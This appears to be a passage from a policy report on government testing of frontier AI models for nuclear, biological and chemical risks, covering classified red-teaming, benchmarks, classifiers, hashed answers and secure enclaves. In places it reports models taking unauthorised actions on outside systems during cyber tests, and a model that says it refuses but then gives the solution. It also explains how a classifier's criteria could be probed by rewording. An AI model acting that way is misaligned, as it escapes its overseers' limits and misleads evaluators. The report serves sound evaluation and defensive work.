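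The developer finally receives a sentence like "Model X gives significant help with nuclear weapons design." Based on this, it can delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, but it doesn't know which answers worried the testers.

Isolation also makes the test less realistic. The isolated copy of Model X can't search the internet as an attacker's chatbot can. The testers can load a library of papers onto the network, but if they leave out the one that would have led the model to Method K, they will underestimate the model's capability. They can also overestimate it if the secret background in their prompts gives the model a hint that no attacker could supply.

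### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-known case began in April 2024, when NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. In November 2024, Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA then red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

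In August 2025, after the pilot had ended, Anthropic said it was still working with NNSA on these evaluations, which it describes as assessing whether its models could help spread nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) instead describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The two aims are compatible, and pursuing both may make testing cheaper, because an agency that wants to use a model for its own work has to install it on a secret network anyway.

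Anthropic has disclosed who did the testing, roughly how long it took and what kind of environment NNSA used, and has described the nuclear filter that came out of the work. It hasn't disclosed the findings, how many experts took part, how they scored the answers, or whether they had a model with reduced safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether NNSA found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more dangerous than Claude 3 Sonnet, or dangerous at all. The filter shows that NNSA learned enough to describe worrying conversations, but it might have been able to do that even if Claude had answered every question badly.

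Anthropic also doesn't say whether the testers used Restricted Data in their questions. The White House directive on testing models with Restricted Data came six months after the tests began. This suggests that the agency couldn't yet do so routinely, although the directive may have formalized an existing practice.

A new NNSA network could, in principle, host such tests. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret/Restricted Data, meaning Restricted Data classified at the Secret level. The system, which AWS helped set up, is the first cloud system with agency-wide approval for this material. It connects NNSA's laboratories, factories and other sites so that people who design weapons parts and people who make them can use the same tools. NNSA also lists simulation, data analysis and its part in the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up scientific discovery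 with AI, among the system's uses.

The announcement doesn't mention testing commercial models for dangerous capabilities. A shared system would make that work easier, because specialists at several laboratories could question the same copy of Model X without travelling. But NNSA would still need the developer's permission to install the model, and the approval covers only the Secret level, so any Top Secret part of a test would have to run elsewhere.

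### CAISI's agreements with developers

NNSA's work with Anthropic covers one subject and one company. CAISI has wider agreements that settle in advance what government testers can do with a developer's models. According to slides from March (NIST, 2026), these agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release, and let it share results with the developer in confidence to improve the model's safeguards and the government's test methods. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can attack the safeguards. Without the waiver, the company might close a tester's account for repeatedly trying to make a model discuss Agent Q.

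Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but does not say whether any of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations took place in one. CAISI's own remit is unclassified testing, so a classified test would presumably depend on another agency's network and experts.

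The TRAINS Taskforce, chaired by CAISI, exists partly to supply what these tests need. Each member agency contributes specialists and technical infrastructure, and the members also plan to carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises together. For a test on Agent Q, CAISI could get Model X from the developer, biologists from the National Institutes of Health could help write the questions, and a national laboratory could provide the accredited network, so no single agency would have to provide all three. NIST includes nuclear and radiological security in the taskforce's remit, although the March slides describe CAISI's own national-security tests as covering only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

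CAISI also has agreements with outside groups, including SecureBio and RAND, that give it access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions. This should work well for unclassified tests. On a classified network, however, SecureBio could send in its questions but not see how the model answered them. If a government biologist then used an intelligence report to improve a question, CAISI might be unable to send the new version back.

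The government can share the findings more widely among its own agencies than outside them. According to NIST, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to other national-security agencies for use in their own work. If a border agency learns that a model has made a particular step of producing Agent Q easier, it can look out for the equipment that step needs. But each agency that receives the findings adds to the risk of a leak, and some will have no part in fixing the model.

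NIST describes product changes that result from this testing as voluntary, so if CAISI tells a company that its model is dangerous, the agreement lets the company decide what to do about it.

### Keeping the model inside

Testers have to keep thieves out of the test system and also stop the model from acting outside it. According to Reuters, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported in the summer of 2026 that models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

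UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests in response. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. The institute calls this the first phase of the work.

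The British testers had given models internet access to match the tools a real hacker would have. A classified network has no internet connection, so the same thing is much less likely to happen there. The changes matter more for unclassified CBRN tests in which a model works through many steps by itself. For example, if the task involves ordering DNA, the testers should build an imitation supplier and make sure the model can't reach a real one.

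Monitoring these tests in real time creates its own secrecy problem. Someone who monitors a test on Agent Q reads the solution to Step 4 as the model writes it, so she needs the same permission as the testers. If the institute uses a second model as the monitor, it has to protect that model's records as well. An outside company could monitor the tests more cheaply, but it would then have the transcripts.

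### What the developer gives up

A developer that puts a copy of its model on a classified network loses control of that copy. It can't see what the testers do with the model, can't add a filter if someone finds a new weakness, and has to trust the testers to delete the copy afterwards. This may worry the developer more than theft, since a classified network is probably harder to break into than most companies' own computers. Losing control matters more when the model has reduced safeguards.

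How much trust is needed depends on the type of access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, to build a matrix of the risks of each type of outside access (RUSI, 2026). For example, a cloud provider could hold a model's weights on a classified system and let testers only send questions and read the answers. This would protect the AI company better than giving testers the weights, but the testers might be unable to train the model further, which is one of the best ways to find out what it can do.

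Developers that already sell models to intelligence agencies take on less new risk from classified testing, because they have accepted most of the risks of letting a government run their models without being able to see how the models are used. Anthropic, for example, started a partnership with AWS and the data company Palantir in November 2024 to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. For other developers, a CBRN test may be the first time they have to consider these risks.

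### Too few experts and too many models

Very few people are experts on both nuclear weapons and language models. The people who know best how to get good answers out of a model work for its developer, and many of them can't get a clearance. Weapons scientists can get one but may have little practice getting a model's best answers. If they ask their questions plainly and accept the first reply, the score will understate what the model can do, and developer staff without clearances can't read the transcripts to catch the problem.

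A backlog of untested models can build up quickly. Suppose 20 cleared specialists can each spare three days a month, and a thorough test takes 60 days of their combined time. They could test one model a month. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The specialists would end that month at least three models behind, without having tested any from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

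Evaluators who work in classified systems can save time by testing only the most capable model from each company, or by asking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run unclassified tests first and refer models with worrying results. Both approaches will sometimes miss a dangerous capability, for example if a model is poor at general chemistry but unusually good at one classified part of a weapon design.

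The delays also mean that the tested version may be older than the one people are using. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public in June 2024, and NNSA's pilot gave the agency until February 2025, eight months later, to test it. Findings made after release can still help the developer build a filter or prepare for its next model, but they can't affect the decision to release the tested model.

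CAISI's access to unreleased models should help with this. However, developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, and the copy on an isolated network doesn't update automatically. A finding about a version from 3 May might not hold for the version the company sells in June. If the report records the exact version tested, the company can see that it differs from the released one, but only another test would show whether the difference matters.

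Even testing a model before its release may now be late. UK AISI argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are appearing earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A company's staff may use a new model for weeks before any government sees it, and someone could steal it during that time.

### Foreign institutes

A foreign institute normally can't send its staff into an American classified network, so it has to accept whatever summary the United States gives it. Alternatively, each government could install the model on its own network and test it with its own secret questions. The British government, for example, could then keep its questions from both the developer and the United States. But the developer would have to entrust the model's weights to another government, and if all ten members of the International Network wanted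 the same arrangement, there would be ten copies to protect.

The US government may also object. ITPro, citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Claude Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may delay foreign testing more than it prevents it.

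British access seems to have recovered quickly. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Other members of the Network, which have weaker ties to Washington, have more reason to worry about losing access.

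Export controls can cut off access even more abruptly. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes an emergency US order earlier in 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied. An order like this would stop a foreign institute's test midway, even if the test used no American secrets and the developer wanted it to continue.

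### Fixing a problem without knowing what it is

Suppose NNSA tells a developer only that Model X gives significant help with nuclear weapons design. The developer's engineers don't know about Problem 3 or Method K. They could make the model refuse every question involving nuclear physics, but that would frustrate many students and reactor engineers. A narrower restriction may block the wrong thing.

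The developer could ask for clearances for a few staff, who could then read the full finding but couldn't explain it to the colleagues who train the model. A cleared employee might know that a proposed filter misses Method K but be unable to tell them why the filter needs changing.

Repeated retesting can disclose what the classification officer removed from the original finding, even if it seems like a better solution. In each round, the developer changes the model and sends it back, and NNSA reports whether the concern has gone away. Suppose the developer suspects ten topics, only one of which is the problem. It blocks five and asks for a new test. If the concern goes away, the problem is among those five; otherwise it is among the other five. By splitting the remaining topics roughly in half each time, the developer can use these yes-or-no reports to identify the right one in at most four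 rounds.

The officer therefore has to judge each answer together with all the earlier ones. She might allow one or two retests and refuse the next, or insist that the developer block all ten topics before NNSA tests the model again. Blocking all ten would keep the secret and probably fix the problem, but the model would also refuse harmless questions on the other nine.

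## Turning secret knowledge into test material that can be shared

A developer can't do much if told only that Model X gives significant help with nuclear weapons design, and NNSA can't add detail without revealing Problem 3 or Method K. NNSA could instead prepare material that is less secret than the finding and more useful to the developer. Officials can list the warning signs of a dangerous conversation without explaining the physics behind them. Experts can write less dangerous questions, chosen because a model that answers them well can probably answer the dangerous ones too. An evaluator can also publish real questions with a scrambled answer key, which lets people check their own answers without revealing the correct ones.

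### A list of warning signs

The list NNSA wrote for Anthropic's nuclear filter had to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

Neither organisation has published the list, but an invented example shows why writing one is difficult. Suppose Method K depends on Property P of some material. The warning sign "asks about Property P" would catch the right people, but it would also reveal to Anthropic's staff that P matters. "Asks about the material and about avoiding export checks" would reveal almost nothing, since anyone would find that suspicious, but it would miss a careful spy who asks only about P. A vaguer list is safer to share but leads the classifier to make more mistakes.

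The two organisations tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, or made-up messages, so that neither had to show the other anything confidential. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

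### No false alarms in about 80 prompts

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It didn't say how many prompts were harmful, but these figures are enough to work it out. Every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, and it missed 5.2% of them. If h is the harmful share of the prompts, then:

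0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 in total, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to nearly 4%. That limit is a little too low, because the calculation treats the prompts as independent, and prompts generated from the same few examples tend to resemble one another.

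A false-alarm rate of about 4% would matter because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose the classifier screens a million conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are harmful, and catches about 95 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, it also flags about 37,000 harmless conversations, so only one flag in roughly 390 is correct. At 0.01%, it flags about 100 harmless conversations, and nearly half the flags are correct. Staff could read every flagged conversation at the lower rate but probably not at the higher one, and the published test can't distinguish between the two rates.

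Anthropic would need about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.01% with the same confidence. Questions about reactors and medical scans aren't secret, so the company could write and check most of them itself and send NNSA only the doubtful ones.

Anthropic tried the classifier on a percentage of real conversations and found false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, identified these as harmless. The company concedes that its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, whereas real conversations are often in between. It says the classifier still performed well, but gives no error rates for real use.

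The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers used deliberately worrying prompts, and a spy would try to sound like a student. He could also keep rewording his question. If each version had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, he would have about even odds of getting through at least once in 13 attempts. By then he would probably have triggered the classifier a dozen times, so Anthropic should review all of a user's flags together instead of judging each message separately.

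Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She would be right if the only danger were that Claude might repeat a secret from its training data, but a model might also work out a secret from published physics, which worries Zhang and Henderson. NNSA presumably knows whether Claude can do this, but it hasn't published its findings, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

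The classifier could reveal part of the list. If it blocked conversations immediately, a user could change one phrase at a time, see which versions got through, and work out what it looks for. They would learn much less from a classifier that only alerts the company's staff. Anthropic also offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. That would protect more chatbots, but if the other developers also receive the list, it could leak from any of them.

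### Questions one step away from the danger

A proxy question is a less dangerous question chosen because success on it predicts success on a dangerous one. The best-known early set of such questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which a group of academics and consultants released in 2024. Li, Pan and colleagues explained in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that developers kept their own tests private, which made it hard for others to study how to make models safer. The benchmark's first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

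The writers looked for knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something dangerous. For Agent Q, a precursor might be a laboratory method that people must master before attempting Step 4. A neighbour might be the same step for a harmless relative of Q, and a component might be one part of Condition K that has ordinary uses.

The team then screened the questions and immediately dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped assess whether the set complied with US export controls. The team had left out some areas of biology from the start because it thought it couldn't safely list them in public.

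Giving every expert a veto makes sense when nobody can take a question back after publication. But the experts judged each question separately, and a set of questions can reveal things that no single question does. Li and colleagues also published the number of questions on each topic. Their topics are broad, such as "dual-use virology", so these numbers probably reveal much less than the number of questions on each step of making Agent Q would.

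The team kept 122 biology questions it had rejected as too sensitive to publish and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy. It ran both sets on two models that anyone can download, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9% (guessing would get 25%). Each model's scores on the private and public sets were similar, both before and after unlearning.

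This evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from two models and the same project produced both sets of questions in the same format. It shows that a public quiz can predict scores on a private one, but not that it can predict whether a model could get a beginner past Step 4. Still, the method is good, and a government could use it with classified questions. NNSA could run a public set and a secret set on ten models inside its own network, then announce only whether the two sets ranked the models in roughly the same order.

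WMDP is no longer much use for measuring the best models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found it already largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. They also thought many of its questions read like a science quiz. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science, reports that several models now match or beat experts on its biology questions. Researchers still use WMDP to study unlearning in small models, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does with Zephyr-7B.

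### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote harder questions for its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and restricted access to them. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. SecureBio chose methods that could be misused and left out routine laboratory work and openly hazardous material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists VCT among the projects the Forum supported through the AI Safety Fund, and says it was meant to test whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous virology.

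The Forum also distributes the test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that VCT is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Developers can therefore compare their models on the same questions, while the public sees the scores and a description. Because the answers aren't on the internet, SecureBio can ask about practical problems that would be riskier to include in a public test. But SecureBio depends on every developer to keep the test secure and out of training data.

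Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, outscoring 94% of the experts, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% that November. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done earlier. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 in July on virology questions that are almost certainly the same test, since Anthropic gives the same expert average.

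The model that beat every expert scored only 52%. This may be partly because SecureBio's multiple-response questions require a model to select all the correct answers. The comparison with experts is only rough, since many of them answered only some of the questions.

Refusals cause more trouble as questions get closer to real weapons. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions. But on another SecureBio test, about pathogens that an expert panel considered especially likely to be misused, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If a model answers only a tenth of the questions, they may well be the mildest tenth, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest. To get a proper score, the evaluator needs a model with reduced safeguards, which milder questions were meant to make less necessary.

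Evaluators can't simply count refusals as failures either. In some of SecureBio's longer tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote that it couldn't help but then continued, sometimes giving part or all of the solution. A marker who stopped reading at the refusal would have rated the model safer than it was.

### When every model passes

Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that a high WMDP score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. A low score is more informative, since a model that gets the basics wrong is unlikely to help much with the rest. Ho and Berg take the same view of biology benchmarks in general. Proxy questions are therefore good for clearing weak models but less useful for the models that governments worry about most, which are no longer weak.

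Saturation also makes a proxy worse at ranking models. Suppose five models score between 85% and 88% on a public test and between 20% and 70% on the government's secret questions. The public scores can't show which model is most dangerous, because they are so close that minor differences in wording could change the order. Someone who checked the proxy two years earlier, when public scores ranged from 30% to 80%, might have found that it worked very well. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the check for each new generation of models.

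Models can still improve on VCT, and Ho and Berg considered it substantially more informative than WMDP because it deals with practical problems. VCT's milder questions also don't seem to overstate what models know about more sensitive subjects. On SecureBio's test about high-concern pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and again beat every expert. But both are written tests, and a person making a weapon also needs equipment, materials and practice.

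*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a widening gap between knowing and doing. It rates models' help with information as large and close to the limit of what tests can measure, but their help across the whole process as "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", meaning that newer models don't always help more. This fits the 2025 laboratory study in which novices got little benefit from chatbots.

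Ho and Berg were cautious about taking comfort from this gap. They thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of hands-on skill, and that Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its protections in 2025 because nobody could rule the danger out. It still seems best to treat a high proxy score as a reason for a developer to add safeguards and pay for slower tests, even though the score doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

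Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, say that SecureBio's AI team has been building tools that test more than whether a model "knows biology". In ABC-Bench, one of the team's tests, models design DNA fragments and write code for a laboratory robot instead of answering questions.

Some developers base their limits on a model's behaviour instead of its knowledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework from xAI that uses WMDP and VCT to measure knowledge, but its stated condition for deploying a model is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a private set developed with SecureBio. This is a reasonable way to check a model's safeguards when most models already know the material. This check offers no protection if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

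### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the real question, rather than a proxy, and hiding only the answer. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

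Suppose the question is "What corrects the failure at Step 4?" and the answer is K. The evaluator publishes the question and the hash of K. A developer asks Model X, hashes its reply and compares the two hashes. If they match, the model was right; otherwise, the developer learns only that this reply was wrong.

Bricman wanted to keep the answers even from the person who organises the test, whom he calls the auditor. His procedure has four steps:

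1. Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers and sends both to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers too.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

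Before hashing each answer, the experts add the text of the question to it, a step known as "salting". An attacker then has to hash a long list of chemical names again for each question, rather than hashing it once and comparing the results with every hashed answer in the set.

This could suit institutes that don't want to share their grading guides with one another. American, British and Japanese biologists could check whether they agree about Step 4 without writing down the answer for each other.

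But they would have to agree on the exact wording, because "Condition K" and "condition K" have different hashes. Bricman says answers should be obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. Troubleshooting questions rarely have answers like that. Two experts might describe the same fix in different words, and the auditor would discard a good question.

Hashing also rules out partial credit, so L would score the same as nonsense. This makes the test cruder, but it has the advantage that a developer who wants to train a model on the answers gets no partial credit to guide the training. Bricman thinks this would make a hashed test a poor training tool.

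### Guessing the answer

An attacker doesn't need to reverse a hash if he can guess the answer. He can hash every plausible answer until one matches. If there are N candidates, each hash takes t seconds, and he has c processor cores working at once, he needs at most about:

N × t ÷ c seconds

At one second per hash on a single core, trying a million candidate answers takes 11.6 days. Trying all four options of a multiple-choice question takes only four seconds, so hashing would not protect the answers to a test like WMDP.

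Bricman's defence is to make hashing slow. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary computer computes about one hash a minute, and each hash uses enough memory to reduce the advantage of specialised chips. Hashing a million candidates would take one core almost two years, though someone who rented 1,000 cores could finish in under 17 hours. An honest tester with 300 questions and ten attempts at each would need 50 hours of processor time, which is inconvenient but feasible.

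Slow hashing can't protect a question that has only a few plausible answers. In the earlier example, Step 4 had twelve possible cures. An attacker with the published hash could find the right one in at most twelve minutes on one core, instead of an average of 13 weeks in the laboratory. Bottleneck questions often have short lists of candidates, because the hard part is knowing which of several sensible ideas works. Hashing may therefore give the least protection to the questions most worth hiding.

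Language models make guessing easier. A model whose first answer is wrong may still have the right one among its best hundred guesses, and an attacker could check all hundred in less than two hours on one core. Bricman recognised this problem, but replied that a hashed test only has to ensure that the answers take a lot of computation to find, and that a model which finds one within a hundred attempts already had the knowledge to some extent.

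The second reply is not very convincing, because a beginner can use the hash to find out which of the model's hundred guesses is right, which he couldn't have worked out himself. The problem will also get worse, because better models will need fewer guesses and nobody can withdraw the hashes once they are public.

Bricman considered releasing only the total number of correct answers. An attacker could still change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed, just as a developer could retest repeatedly to find out what NNSA had removed from a report.

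He also worried that the questions would draw attention to dangerous subjects. According to a document he cites from an al-Qaeda hard drive, the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. One remedy he suggests is to hide the important questions among many unimportant ones. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and get every important one wrong, or score 10% and get them all right.

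Another weakness is that a developer grades its own model and can lie about the result. Bricman hoped that cryptography might one day let a developer prove its score without revealing the model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) instead proposes running the whole test inside a secure enclave and sending the evaluator only overall scores.

A hashed answer key seems unsuitable for classified nuclear answers because anyone could use it to confirm a correct guess, and the "no comment" rule forbids officials from giving such confirmation.

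### Which method suits which secret

| Method | What can leak | What the test loses | Whom people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Hints about which topics matter | It finds suspicious conversations but doesn't measure what the model can do | The agency that writes the list and the company that applies it |
| Public proxy questions | Little, if the screening works | The most relevant questions; scores also inflate as models learn the test | The experts who screen the questions |
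| Restricted proxy questions | Practical knowledge, if any holder is careless | Outsiders can't check the questions or answers | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Hashed answers | The questions, and any answer that someone can guess | Near misses and answers with several possible wordings | The experts who agree on the answers, and the developer that reports the score |

For Device N, warning signs seem the best of these, because NNSA can decide how much each line reveals and doesn't have to release any answers. Their main drawback is that nobody can use a list of warning signs to determine whether Model X is more dangerous than Model Y, so NNSA still has to find that out on its own network.

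For Agent Q, a restricted test like VCT is probably better than hashing. Private experts can write and mark it, and it can get closer to Step 4 than any public test. Hashing makes sense mainly when there are an enormous number of possible answers and only one way to write the correct one, such as a long exact number, and few facts that help a beginner are like that.

A foreign institute's access would depend on the method. The Kenyan institute can download WMDP today, though it would learn little about the newest models. It could run VCT if SecureBio gave it a copy. NNSA's list would be harder to get, because the agency's permission to show it to staff at Anthropic, an American company, doesn't cover sending it to another government.

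## Evaluations in which neither side sees the other's data

The Kenyan institute could also write its own secret questions about Agent Q, but it would then face the usual choice between showing them to the developer and asking for the model's weights.

Developers usually protect a tester's questions by promising not to log them. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report mostly by staff of Google and the non-profit OpenMined, accepts that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but warns that questions could still enter training data by accident. Google and its partners mainly worry that this would inflate scores, whereas a CBRN evaluator also has to keep the developer's staff from reading the questions. A developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but as far as Google and its partners know, none has ever given a frontier model's weights to an outside evaluator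 just to keep a benchmark private.

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights. So far, testers have run these evaluations in secure enclaves.

### How an enclave keeps a secret

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in the processor, which destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at the data centre who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

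The enclave keeps out the machine's operator, but the institute also needs to know which program is running inside, since a program could send the questions to the developer. The chip shows this with an attestation, a signed report of exactly which code the enclave is running. The chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program, and signs the hashes. The institute checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If anyone has changed even one character of the software, the hashes won't match and the institute does not send its questions.

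The institute can't work out what a program does from its hash. Ideally, the programmers publish the source code and set up the build so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file with the same hash. The institute also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Finally, the report contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Only that enclave can decrypt what the institute encrypts with it.

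### A test on Agent Q, step by step

Suppose a Japanese institute has 200 questions about Agent Q and wants to try them on Model X. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Each side gives the other a mock version of its own material, such as made-up questions in the right format, so that both can write code without seeing anything real. They agree on the code, on what will leave the enclave and on who will receive it.
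2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
4. The developer encrypts and uploads the weights. The institute does the same with its questions and grading guide.
5. Both sides give their final approval, and the enclave runs the test.
6. The enclave releases only the agreed output, for example "112 out of 200", and shuts down, which erases everything else.

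Agreeing on the code is difficult because the code can itself be secret. The developer's code shows how its model works, and the institute's marking program may contain Condition K. *Double Blind Evals* suggests letting each side hide parts of its code within strict limits. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. OpenMined's software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The institute therefore knows that the developer's hidden code can't transmit the questions, even though it doesn't know what that code calculates.

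### The first pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's secret data. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip (GPU) of the kind that runs most large AI models.

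The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result, so people spent most of the time reviewing and approving steps. Participants also found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the steps, but not that either would trust an enclave with a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this central goal remained unmet in 2024.

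Google announced the first test with real secrets in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against confidential prompts. The model is small enough to run on a single H100. The first evaluator, a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, which were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

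The Singapore test is the closest precedent for what a foreign CBRN institute would need, because a government body tested an American company's closed model without showing the company its questions. But neither set of prompts was classified, and the 2024 trial used only public data, so none of these pilots protected classified CBRN material. The AILuminate test also seems to have measured mainly whether Gemini would give a harmful response, not whether it could get a beginner past Step 4.

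*Double Blind Evals* reports neither scores nor the number of prompts, so it is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe Gemini is. Its figure for the slowdown, under 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from a measurement during the pilot. Google and its partners say that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does. The 2024 timings are consistent with that, though a five-row test would have put little load on the hardware.

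### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version built at the University of Cambridge. Only a single overall result can leave the enclave. The enclave also signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the exact model, test code and questions, and publishes this record in a public log. Members of the public who later use the model can check that it is the one that was tested.

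After a classified test, such a record would show whether the Model X on sale is the version the government tested. The check works only if the public version also runs in an enclave.

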